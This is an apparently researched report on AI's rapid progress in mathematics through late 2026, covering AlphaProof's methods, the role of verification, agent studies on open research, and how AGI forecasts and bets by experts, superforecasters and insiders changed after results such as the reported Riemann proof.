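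A related market, Manifold's *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?*, stood at 19% in October 2025. It requires AI to solve any written problem that a team of Fields medallists could solve. This is much harder than producing a single famous proof, because AI would fail the test by missing even one such problem. The best AI was still short of this standard in June 2026, when it missed some of the First Proof problems. The market is cancelled if AGI arrives first, so the 19% is not the overall chance of superhuman mathematics.

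### Where each forecast stands

None of the formal questions or bets had resolved by early December 2026. "Met in substance" means that the mathematical event has happened, even if the written terms require something more.

| Forecast | Main condition | Status |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP, Millennium problem by 2027 | Clay Institute reports a solution | Met in substance, but almost certainly not on the terms |
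| LEAP, Millennium problem by 2030 and 2040 | Clay Institute reports a solution | Met in substance; terms still open |
| LEAP, 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 | Score on Tiers 1–3 | Probably met in substance; runs until 2030 |
| Metaculus, independent AI | AI works alone and a journal publishes the result | Open |
| Manifold, year of a Millennium solution | AI produces a formally accepted proof | Arguably met in substance; terms unclear |
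| Litt and Besiroglu | AI writes top-level papers alone by 2030 | Open; Litt expects to lose |
| Manifold, superhuman mathematics | AI matches a team of Fields medallists on any problem | Open |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | DeepMind solves a Millennium problem by about July 2026 | Missed; OpenAI announced a result in September |
| Tao, 2023 | AI is a reliable co-author by 2026 | Largely met; no formal terms |
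| Gowers, 2000 | Computers transform pure mathematics within a century | Under way; no formal terms |

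## Why was mathematics fast, and is other work like it?

AI companies progressed quickly in mathematics largely because computers can easily check so much mathematical work. Easy checking gives a model a great deal of practice and lets its developers separate good attempts from bad ones. If this fully explains the progress, the olympiad medals and the Riemann proof are a poor guide to how soon AI will be good at medicine, management or AI research. OpenAI's researchers say their methods apply more broadly. The evidence from other work is still limited, but it mostly shows that AI is better at carrying out plans than at judging whether they are good, which it does badly.

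### Training on answers that a program can mark

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then improve its mathematics with reinforcement learning. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program compares each final answer with the answer key, and training makes the steps in the successful solutions more likely. Nobody has to read the solutions, so developers can repeat this for as many problems as they can find.

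But a lucky guess at a short answer earns the same reward as a proof. Epoch AI cited this reliance on short answers as a reason language models were much weaker than AlphaProof at writing proofs before the 2025 olympiad. Google had avoided the problem by using Lean to check AlphaProof's proofs.

### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof treats a proof as a kind of board game. The position consists of what the system may assume and what it still has to prove. A move is a tactic, a short command that changes the position. For example, if the goal is to show that some prime is larger than n, one useful tactic introduces p, the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Dividing n! + 1 by any number from 2 to n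 leaves a remainder of 1, so p must be larger than n. Lean carries out each legal move and rejects the others.

In AlphaProof, a neural network with 3 billion parameters reads the position, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program tries the suggestions, spending most of its time on the lines that look most promising. Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need proofs. AlphaProof then uses the estimate for the longest part, so if one part needs four more steps and another needs ten, it counts the position as ten steps from the end, not fourteen.

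Google first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. In the main stage, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove new statements and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted. This required far more problems than people had written in Lean, so Google used a language model to turn about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslations did little harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement and Lean could still check the attempt. Few other subjects have exercises that remain useful for training after such errors.

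The main stage used about 80,000 chip-days of computing, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's chips for 20 days. By the end, AlphaProof's network had learned which moves were worth trying, so the system could solve about 30% of past olympiad problems, excluding geometry, with only 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions couldn't match that even with vastly more search.

Using more computing on each problem also helped, but the gains required far more of it. Going from two chip-minutes to 12 chip-hours per problem, 360 times as much, raised the success rate by a little over ten percentage points. Training on simpler or more general variants of the remaining problems added another 15 points, but took hundreds of chip-days per problem.

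AlphaProof needed all this computing even though Lean could check its proofs perfectly. Easy checking also depends on people having first built a library, even in mathematics. Lean's library, Mathlib, lacked much of what was needed for olympiad geometry, so Google had to build a separate system for it. Nature Asia (2025) reports that AlphaProof's developers acknowledge limits on other kinds of difficult problem as well.

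### Longer thinking and more attempts

The reasoning models that won gold in 2025 could backtrack when an approach failed, which a model can't do if it has to answer at once. But in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview recorded soon after the contest, Noam Brown pointed out that if a model reasons for 1,500 hours, testing it takes just as long, or about two months. Feedback therefore slows as tasks get longer, even in mathematics.

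Developers can also run many attempts at the same time. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

On average, the developers then have three correct solutions and 297 wrong ones, and they need a way to tell them apart. The table assumes a checker that accepts every correct solution and some wrong ones.

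| Share of wrong solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted, on average | Share of accepted solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| All (no checking) | 297 | 1% |
| 1 in 20 | 15 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 | 91% |
| None | 0 | 100% |

Even when a checker catches 95% of the errors, most of what it accepts here is wrong. With Lean, in the last row, the developers get the full benefit of all 300 attempts. Without a checker, 300 attempts would be no better than one.

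Real attempts also aren't independent, because copies of the same model tend to get stuck in the same places. OpenAI's team used a lot of computing power on problem 6 in 2025, and the model still gave no answer. Before that contest, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran OpenAI's o4-mini-high 100 times on problem 5 from 2024 without a single success. With a 3% chance per attempt, it would probably have succeeded at least once, so its true chance was probably lower. If it was zero, no number of attempts would have helped.

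### Dividing a problem among agents

A group of AI agents can split a theorem into smaller claims, work on them separately and assemble the results. If nobody checks the pieces, a proof that needs 20 claims, each proved correctly 95% of the time, is right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Lean checks each piece, so an agent whose proof fails can try again, and the others can rely on a finished piece without rereading it.

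Mathematical work can be divided cleanly enough to make very large groups of agents practical, such as the roughly 10,000 that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem. Most other projects are harder to divide. For example, people who split up the design of a clinical trial may not discover a mistake in one part until the results come in.

### The argument that mathematics is a special case

The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects AI to become superhuman in narrow fields where software can generate unlimited practice and mark it almost perfectly. He counts chess, Go, formal mathematics and parts of programming among these fields, and thinks AI is already becoming superhuman in the most formal areas of mathematics. But he doesn't think superhuman mathematics implies superhuman judgment elsewhere.

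Forecasters also underestimated AI in programming, another field where a computer can mark the work. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though that score is rough because it represents five problems out of only 15.

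Mathematics also needs no laboratory. *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence*, a column in News India Times, contrasts it with cancer research, where experiments on living systems take years. The column cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation that Los Alamos, where the physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Making the physicists' work free and instant would therefore have saved very little of the money.

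If experiments take 80% of a project's time and thinking takes 20%, an AI that thinks instantly makes the project only 1.25 times as fast. If it also chooses experiments well enough to need only half as many, the project becomes 2.5 times as fast. The column concedes that intelligence might improve the hit rate. The main uncertainty for any field that depends on experiments is how large that improvement can be.

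The statement of an open problem in mathematics also usually contains everything the solver needs and makes clear what would count as success. By contrast, someone asked to improve a hospital first has to find out what is wrong with it, and people will disagree about whether the changes worked. Brown said in 2025 that coming up with good problems was still a challenge for the models.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, an essay on an effective-altruism forum, argues that most skills take practice, and that for most work the data a model would need to practise on doesn't exist. The essay also argues that simulations and machine-written data won't fill the gap, partly because automated researchers can't judge success at tasks they don't yet understand.

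Two other causes of the progress in mathematics give less support to the argument that mathematics is a special case. One is effort. Sequoia's interviewer remembered seeing an olympiad gold medal on OpenAI's slides for investors in 2021, and AI companies have spent heavily on mathematics since. Similar effort might produce quick progress elsewhere. The other is wide reading combined with persistence. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis uses many ideas that people had toyed with but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine. A model that is widely read and persistent should be useful in any subject with a large literature, whether or not a computer can check the work.

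### How general were OpenAI's methods?

OpenAI's olympiad team responds to the special-case argument by saying that it chose general techniques over Lean because informal reasoning can address far more of the world's problems than formal proof can. Brown said that OpenAI had already used these techniques in other systems or planned to. The core team had three people and the final push took about two months, which would be surprisingly quick for a system built only for olympiads.

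A general-purpose model disproved the unit distance conjecture ten months after the olympiad, which is good evidence that a company can produce research mathematics without a dedicated theorem prover. But this result is still in mathematics, so it doesn't show that the methods work in other fields.

The training is much harder to assess from outside. The team declined to give details of how its agents worked together and did not publish how it rewarded good proofs. Brown has also said that the preparation included collecting and training on high-quality mathematical data. A general method can still need specialised practice in each new field, and the sceptics complain that most fields have nothing suitable to practise on.

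"Hard to verify" is also a matter of degree. An expert may take hours to mark an olympiad proof, but experts usually end up agreeing. They agree much less about research papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. If OpenAI's account is right, its team removed the need for a program that marks the answer, but training a model on work that experts can't agree about is a further step.

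Sequoia's interviewer asked whether being great at competition mathematics makes a model great at everything else. Alexander Wei answered that the team had focused on better reinforcement learning and was excited about using it to improve models in other areas. He was claiming that the *method* will transfer. A stronger claim would be that the *skill* transfers, so that a model trained on proofs also writes better legal arguments without any legal training.

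Researchers could test the stronger claim by giving extra mathematical training to one of two copies of a model and comparing both on unrelated tasks. They could test whether the method transfers by applying it to legal or medical work and comparing the results with those of ordinary training. OpenAI's team reported neither comparison in the interview, and Sheryl Hsu, its third member, described the wider use of the techniques as a "hope". Wei predicted that the model would probably do well on the written part of the Physics Olympiad but that the experimental part would take longer.

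### AI agents on open research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on research that a program cannot grade. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of credit for its reasoning, extra computing for experiments and full access to the web. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

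The agents did all of the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 study collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which was too pessimistic. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those the human authors had started with, but gave up on the best ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six statistics of its own design, found nothing useful and concluded that there was nothing to find. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their credit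 unspent.

An AI reviewer that the agents could consult had raised the same objection as Nguyen. It never accepted a draft over 15 rounds of revision, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts as rewards, and research would become trainable much as mathematics is. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their study can't show whether AI reviewers are reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as reliable.

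Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. However, the agents' failures were basic, and GPT-5.6 Sol, working with OpenAI's own software, made nearly all the same mistakes when the researchers repeated one of the tests. The study is harder to compare with the results in mathematics, because OpenAI's unit distance proof came from a different, unreleased model, and companies have released stronger models since the study. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the models and not from the type of work.

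### What OpenAI's own research tasks show

OpenAI has much more data about AI research, from its own staff's use of agents. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

Naam read the same data less favourably. The models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes. The longest tasks they could complete 80% of the time would take a person roughly 15 minutes, and this limit was about the same in July as over the whole period from January. In a November update, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* put the limit at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google.

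Those tasks are short compared with an extrapolation from METR's benchmark, which gives a length 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap comes from a difference in measurement. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full factor of ten still leaves a gap of three to four times. The remaining gap fits the special-case argument, because benchmark designers have to choose tasks that a machine can mark.

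The success rate on longer tasks has nevertheless risen quickly. According to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks the researchers chose to delegate. Naam's 80% standard is the right one for judging whether AI can work unsupervised, since a long project requires many successful steps in a row. A researcher who can check the result and try again benefits at much lower success rates.

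The results by type of work don't fit the checkability argument neatly. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code for the systems that run finished models. People can test such code by running it, so it should have been one of the easier cases. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks building research infrastructure. Communication had the highest rate of these three, even though it is hard to mark objectively. The tasks may have differed in length, and people may accept a passable summary more readily than passable software. Even so, how well AI does a task clearly depends on more than whether a machine can mark it.

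The evidence on ideas is closer to what Kirgis and colleagues found. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea they named in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Others complained that agents still lacked "research taste". The change is small, and the evidence for it depends on people's memories of who thought of what, but it suggests that the human lead in ideas may be shrinking.

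### What would count against each view?

People who see mathematics as a special case expect AI to stay far ahead there and in programming, and to improve much more slowly where feedback takes years or experts disagree. In cancer research, they would expect AI to suggest better candidate drugs without shortening the trials much. They would have to change their minds if agents began passing tests like the one by Kirgis and colleagues across many papers and several fields, or if AI cut the number of failed drug trials enough that new treatments arrived several times faster.

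Brown expects the remaining obstacles to fall one after another. Models learned to reason, then to reason about tasks that are hard to verify, and he saw no fundamental barrier to their posing new questions. On this view, other fields should follow mathematics after a fairly short delay. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), Zvi saw a substantial chance that AI would fully automate AI research, or even do every task that people do on a computer, during 2027. The general-methods view will look much weaker if several more generations of models keep solving famous problems but still fail at open research despite serious efforts to train them for it.

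Optimists can explain slow progress in a field by saying it needs one more year, and sceptics can decide, once AI has mastered a field, that its work was easy to check. A fair test would rank fields beforehand by how easy their work is to check, and then see whether AI improves in that order. The ranking could perhaps use how often two experts agree about a piece of work and how long they take to find out whether it succeeded.

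*A Bear Case*, an essay predicting limited AI progress, doubted that training on checkable problems would produce major new ideas, even in fields like mathematics. But it admitted that if AI did solve mathematics, the consequences would be hard to estimate and might invalidate its other predictions. AI hasn't solved mathematics as a whole, but it has come close enough that anyone who shared the essay's doubts has good reason to reconsider those predictions.

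## Do these results show whose AGI forecast to trust?

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from February 2022, Christiano said that an AI winning an olympiad gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He said a gold medal might also raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. In a hard takeoff, AI goes abruptly from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

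The size of these changes is easier to see in odds. A 25% probability is odds of 1:3 and 40% is odds of 2:3, so a gold medal would double his odds on transformative AI by 2040. It would multiply his odds on a hard takeoff by about 2.3, from 3:7 to 1:1.

Under Bayes' rule, the doubling implies that Christiano thought gold was twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't. Since he gave gold an 8% chance overall, its chance was about 13% if transformative AI was coming by then and 6% if it wasn't. The same figures imply that winning the bet, with no gold medal in four contests, would have lowered his 25% only to about 24%.

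He also planned for the possibility that an AI would win gold in only some of the four years and be unable to solve the hardest problems. He would then update in the same direction, but the update would be "somewhat more limited". This is what happened in 2025, so under his plan the result justified less than a doubling.

Christiano thought the bet had little bearing on his deeper disagreements with Yudkowsky. Both were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so a gold medal couldn't show which of them understood intelligence better. Christiano did think a gold medal would support Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, and would suggest that Christiano's own error bars were too narrow. But wider error bars make very late dates more likely as well as very early ones.

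Questions closer to the real disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano take much longer to settle. Yudkowsky suggested asking whether the world economy would double within four years before advanced AI ended the world, or whether anyone would spend $10 trillion on training one model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth but pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended first.

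Commenters had objected to giving Yudkowsky even one bit of credit, and Christiano added two reasons of his own. People already had other evidence about the two men, which wasn't independent of this bet. The bet also compared a few hours of thinking by each man, while readers wanted to know whose general picture of AI was right.

### Accuracy and long-run views in the XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute divided the XPT's participants into quarters by their scores on the 38 resolved questions and compared each group's estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy up to 2025 and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

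This shows only that the accurate participants didn't share a view that outsiders could adopt. Short-run accuracy may still be useful for judging long-run forecasts, but this can't be tested yet because nobody knows which long-run forecasts are right. The institute was also comparing estimates of catastrophe, which differ from AGI dates because someone can expect AGI by 2030 and still think it will be safe.

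The accuracy scores also mix AI with nuclear weapons, hydrogen and other unrelated subjects, which could hide a real link between skill at forecasting AI and views on AI risk. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, but that skill accounts for only a tenth of the variation in people's scores, with the rest due to luck and performance on other subjects. The measured correlation would be only about 0.09 (0.3 × √0.1). Among 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so the institute would probably have missed the link.

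Scoring people only on AI would be more relevant, but the institute had just four such questions, and they shared a cause.

### One result, then five

Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, a generalist and a company insider. There are five mathematical milestones that AI might reach, and both forecasters think all five depend on whether reasoning models improve quickly. If they do, each milestone has a 90% chance. If they don't, each has a 2% chance. The generalist gives fast improvement a 10% probability and the insider gives it 40%. Their probabilities for any one milestone are then

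generalist: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 10.8%

insider: 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 37.2%.

The insider gave one milestone 3.4 times the probability that the generalist did. Once AI reaches that milestone, a reader who weighted the two forecasters equally should raise the insider's weight from 50% to 77.5%.

AI then reaches the other four milestones. The second success hardly separates the two forecasters, because after the first one the generalist also thinks reasoning models are probably improving quickly. The generalist gives the second milestone a 75% chance and the insider gives it 87%. A reader who treats the five milestones as independent misses this, multiplies the odds in the insider's favor by 3.4 each time, and becomes almost certain that the insider is right.

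| Milestones reached | Odds for the insider, treated as independent | Insider's weight | Odds for the insider, with the shared cause | Insider's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 to 1 | 77.5% | 3.4 to 1 | 77.5% |
| 2 | 12 to 1 | 92% | 4.0 to 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 485 to 1 | 99.8% | 4.0 to 1 | 80% |

The odds can't go above 4 to 1, however many milestones AI reaches, because the insider gave fast improvement four times the generalist's probability.

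Suppose the generalist gives AGI a 15% chance by 2035 and the insider gives it 60%. A reader who weights the two forecasts equally starts with an average of 37.5%. As the weights change, the average rises to 50% after one milestone and 51% after all five. If the reader treated the milestones as independent, the average would rise to 60%, the same as the insider's forecast.

Even 51% is too high if the reader has left out a plausible third forecaster, who agrees with the insider about mathematics but gives AGI only a 15% chance, perhaps because computers can check mathematics far more easily than most work. If the reader starts by trusting all three equally, the average forecast for AGI is 30%, and five milestones raise it only to 35%. Each milestone supports the insider and the third forecaster equally, so further theorems can't show which of them is right, but evidence from other kinds of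 work can.

The numbers are invented, but the real results have a similar structure, since most of them came from reasoning models. The Riemann proof adds evidence that another solved problem from a long list would not. thezvi points out that until then, sceptics could ask whether AI was solving the famous problems that happened to be easy for machines. That explanation doesn't work for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance. But the proof is still evidence about mathematics, and the third forecaster could have expected it.

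### How did AGI forecasts move?

Forecasters did not generally move to earlier dates after the olympiad medals. On Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general" AI moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. A month after the contest, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, judged that the year's progress was probably somewhat faster than usual but not much faster. He based this mainly on the length of software tasks that AI could complete, which was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024. He had thought a much larger jump was possible.

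Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts that the LEAP panel made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panellists forecast when most of them would agree that AGI existed. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

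The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it did happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would be by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047. Because the dates are conditional, "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates the experts' confidence. Their overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40%, which is half of 80%.

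The superforecasters' AGI date is three years earlier than the experts', which makes it harder to use the XPT to choose between the groups. The experts were less wrong about AI in 2022, but following them in 2026 would make a reader's AGI date slightly later. Superforecasters also expected AI to succeed sooner at software tasks that take a person eight hours. Their median date for an 80% success rate was 2028, while the experts' was 2030.

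Superforecasters seem to have changed their minds more than experts did. LEAP asked both groups twice, nine months apart, to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap between the groups.

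The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario of very fast progress, moved its forecast much further. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. In August, the group reported that its dates had become only slightly earlier (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

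The largest change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused around 80% of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

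They called METR's report the biggest single reason for the change, and the Riemann proof came ten days later. Their earlier updates also relied on programming and revenue, so mathematics had little influence on their dates. They had not foreseen the acceleration either. Three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of their model put the chance of a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's report below 4%. METR's own estimate was rough, since METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate.

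| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier forecast | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 (August 2026) | Probably 2027 (November 2026) |
| Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | Median about 2030 | Median 2027 (November 2026) |
| LEAP superforecasters | AGI, if before 2100 | First asked in 2026 | Median 2047 (spring 2026) |
| LEAP experts | AGI, if before 2100 | First asked in 2026 | Median 2050 (spring 2026) |
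| Christiano | Transformative AI, then superintelligence | 25% by 2040 (February 2022) | One in three within a year, without a slowdown (November 2026) |
| Erdil | Full automation | | Median 2040 (November 2026) |

Christiano's forecast has moved far more than his olympiad plan allowed for. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. That is a harder milestone than transformative AI, yet he now gives it a higher chance of arriving within 12 months than he previously gave transformative AI of arriving within 18 years.

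The olympiad can't explain a change that large. In his November lectures, published in full in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano pointed to alarming developments over the previous three to six months. Rob Wiblin's summary compares the coming automation of AI research with what has already happened in mathematics, but this comparison isn't the main evidence. Christiano lost the olympiad bet, but trusting his forecast no longer means expecting advanced AI to arrive late.

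### What changed after the Riemann proof?

A week after the proof, Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil put the chance of AI surpassing any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation was still 2040.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether AI can make itself much better without more computer chips. Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to find so many improvements that progress speeds up dramatically. Erdil doubts there is enough evidence for a feedback loop that strong. The Riemann proof doesn't settle this, because AI research, unlike a proof, requires large experiments.

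Traders reacted more strongly. In real-money markets, the chance that somebody would settle the P versus NP problem before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every puzzle whose answers it can quickly check. The odds rose at least 19-fold, whereas Christiano had planned to double his odds on transformative AI after a gold medal. thezvi called the traders' response an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low.

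His views had barely changed, because earlier results in mathematics had already persuaded him. Someone who expected the proof should barely change their views when it appears. Much of the difference between people's reactions in November came from how much they had expected.

Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* describes one of the strongest reactions. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued that the proof marks the arrival of superintelligence and that AI will soon automate all AI research. He thought AI already had more than the raw intelligence that everyday engineering and business require in late 2024, when it mastered a school mathematics competition, but he said it lacked the context, know-how and knowledge of each field. People who forecast a late AGI date say much the same, and a proof about prime numbers doesn't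 show how quickly AI will acquire them.

### Were insiders right about mathematics?

Few company insiders published dated forecasts about mathematics. Demis Hassabis was nearly right about Navier–Stokes, although a competitor announced the result. In July 2025, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict the progress on open problems. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". Anthropic's prediction of Nobel-level ability by 2027 isn't due yet.

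Published AI researchers did much worse. In a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, more than 1,000 people with papers at top conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians could be just as far off. Thirty-five days before the Riemann proof, Terence Tao suggested "maybe 2050" for that problem, although his forecast of AI co-authors by 2026 had been good. Daniel Litt lost $200 to Matt Schwartz, who had bet him at even odds in December 2024 that a proof would exist by the end of 2026.

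Hassabis and Schmidt may look good partly because people remember the bold predictions that came true. In July 2026 a social-media user called Myk wrote a mock diary in which the Riemann hypothesis fell on 21 November, the day the Lean communities certified the proof. In the same diary, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, already proved in 1931, fell the following February, so the diary is not a reliable source for AGI dates.

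Hassabis could also see his own team's work on Navier–Stokes. That is a good reason to trust his forecast for the next year and a half of that project, but no company has an early version of AGI to inspect. An insider's advantage should also shrink as forecasts look further ahead.

Todd finds that company leaders were a little too optimistic about AI as a whole, and that things they expected in six months usually took six to 18. Anthropic made its prediction about two years ahead, so multiplying that time by up to three gives a date as late as 2031, well before LEAP's 2050. But Todd's rule comes from short-range predictions, and nobody has shown that it works over several years.

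Their record outside mathematics is worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by early September and counted only the olympiad gold as a success. The failures included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often insiders are right. Still, Musk and Altman were wrong about general intelligence and ordinary work, which are much closer to AGI than proving a theorem is.

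Insiders also disagree with one another, so someone who decided to trust them would still have to choose which ones. Erdil and Wang both work for large AI companies, but one expects full automation around 2040 and the other thinks superintelligence is arriving now.

### Should people with late AGI dates bring them forward?

The case for earlier dates is that generalists keep underestimating AI progress. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, and that the misses went well beyond mathematics. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Random errors would fall about equally in both directions. When nearly all of them are on the slow side, the obvious correction is to expect things sooner.

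The olympiad result should have been a warning, but the panels continued to underestimate progress afterwards. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the LEAP panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd explains that he had set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and the faster one continued.

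Mathematical ability may also help AI to improve itself. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including AI research. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says that such proofs seem similar to the mathematical work needed to make models more capable. If so, the mathematics results matter more than an equally impressive result in, say, music.

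It is harder to say how far the dates should move. In 2022, the superforecasters' median forecast put olympiad gold about 13 years away, and AI reached it in less than three. By 2026, the superforecasters knew about their earlier mistakes and had changed their views of AI. Shrinking the 21 years between spring 2026 and their AGI median of 2047 in the same proportion, which gives about 2031, would therefore count the same mistakes twice.

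The case for keeping a late date starts with the definition of AGI. LEAP's AGI has to beat very good professionals in every non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the last occupation in which AI does this. A person can expect AI to prove every famous conjecture by 2030 and still think it will take decades to become an excellent negotiator or head teacher. Understanding AI describes a hypothetical world in which AI solves the hardest mathematics problems but struggles to plan a wedding.

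There is evidence that AI progress is slower in other work. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right, so the cautious outlook that failed on mathematics has done well on the economy. Naam's figures on OpenAI's research tasks also suggest slower progress, and the gap between those figures and the faster forecasts widened from June to October 2026.

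But this defence does more to support a late AGI date than to support trust in the people who gave one, because few of them said in advance that mathematics would come first and the rest much later. The researchers in the 2024 survey put a Millennium-type result in the 2050s. Someone who had forecast a famous proof by 2027 and AGI in 2050 would now deserve more trust on both. If they expected both around 2050, they got one of two similar forecasts wrong, and they need a reason for keeping the AGI date that doesn't depend on having misjudged mathematics.

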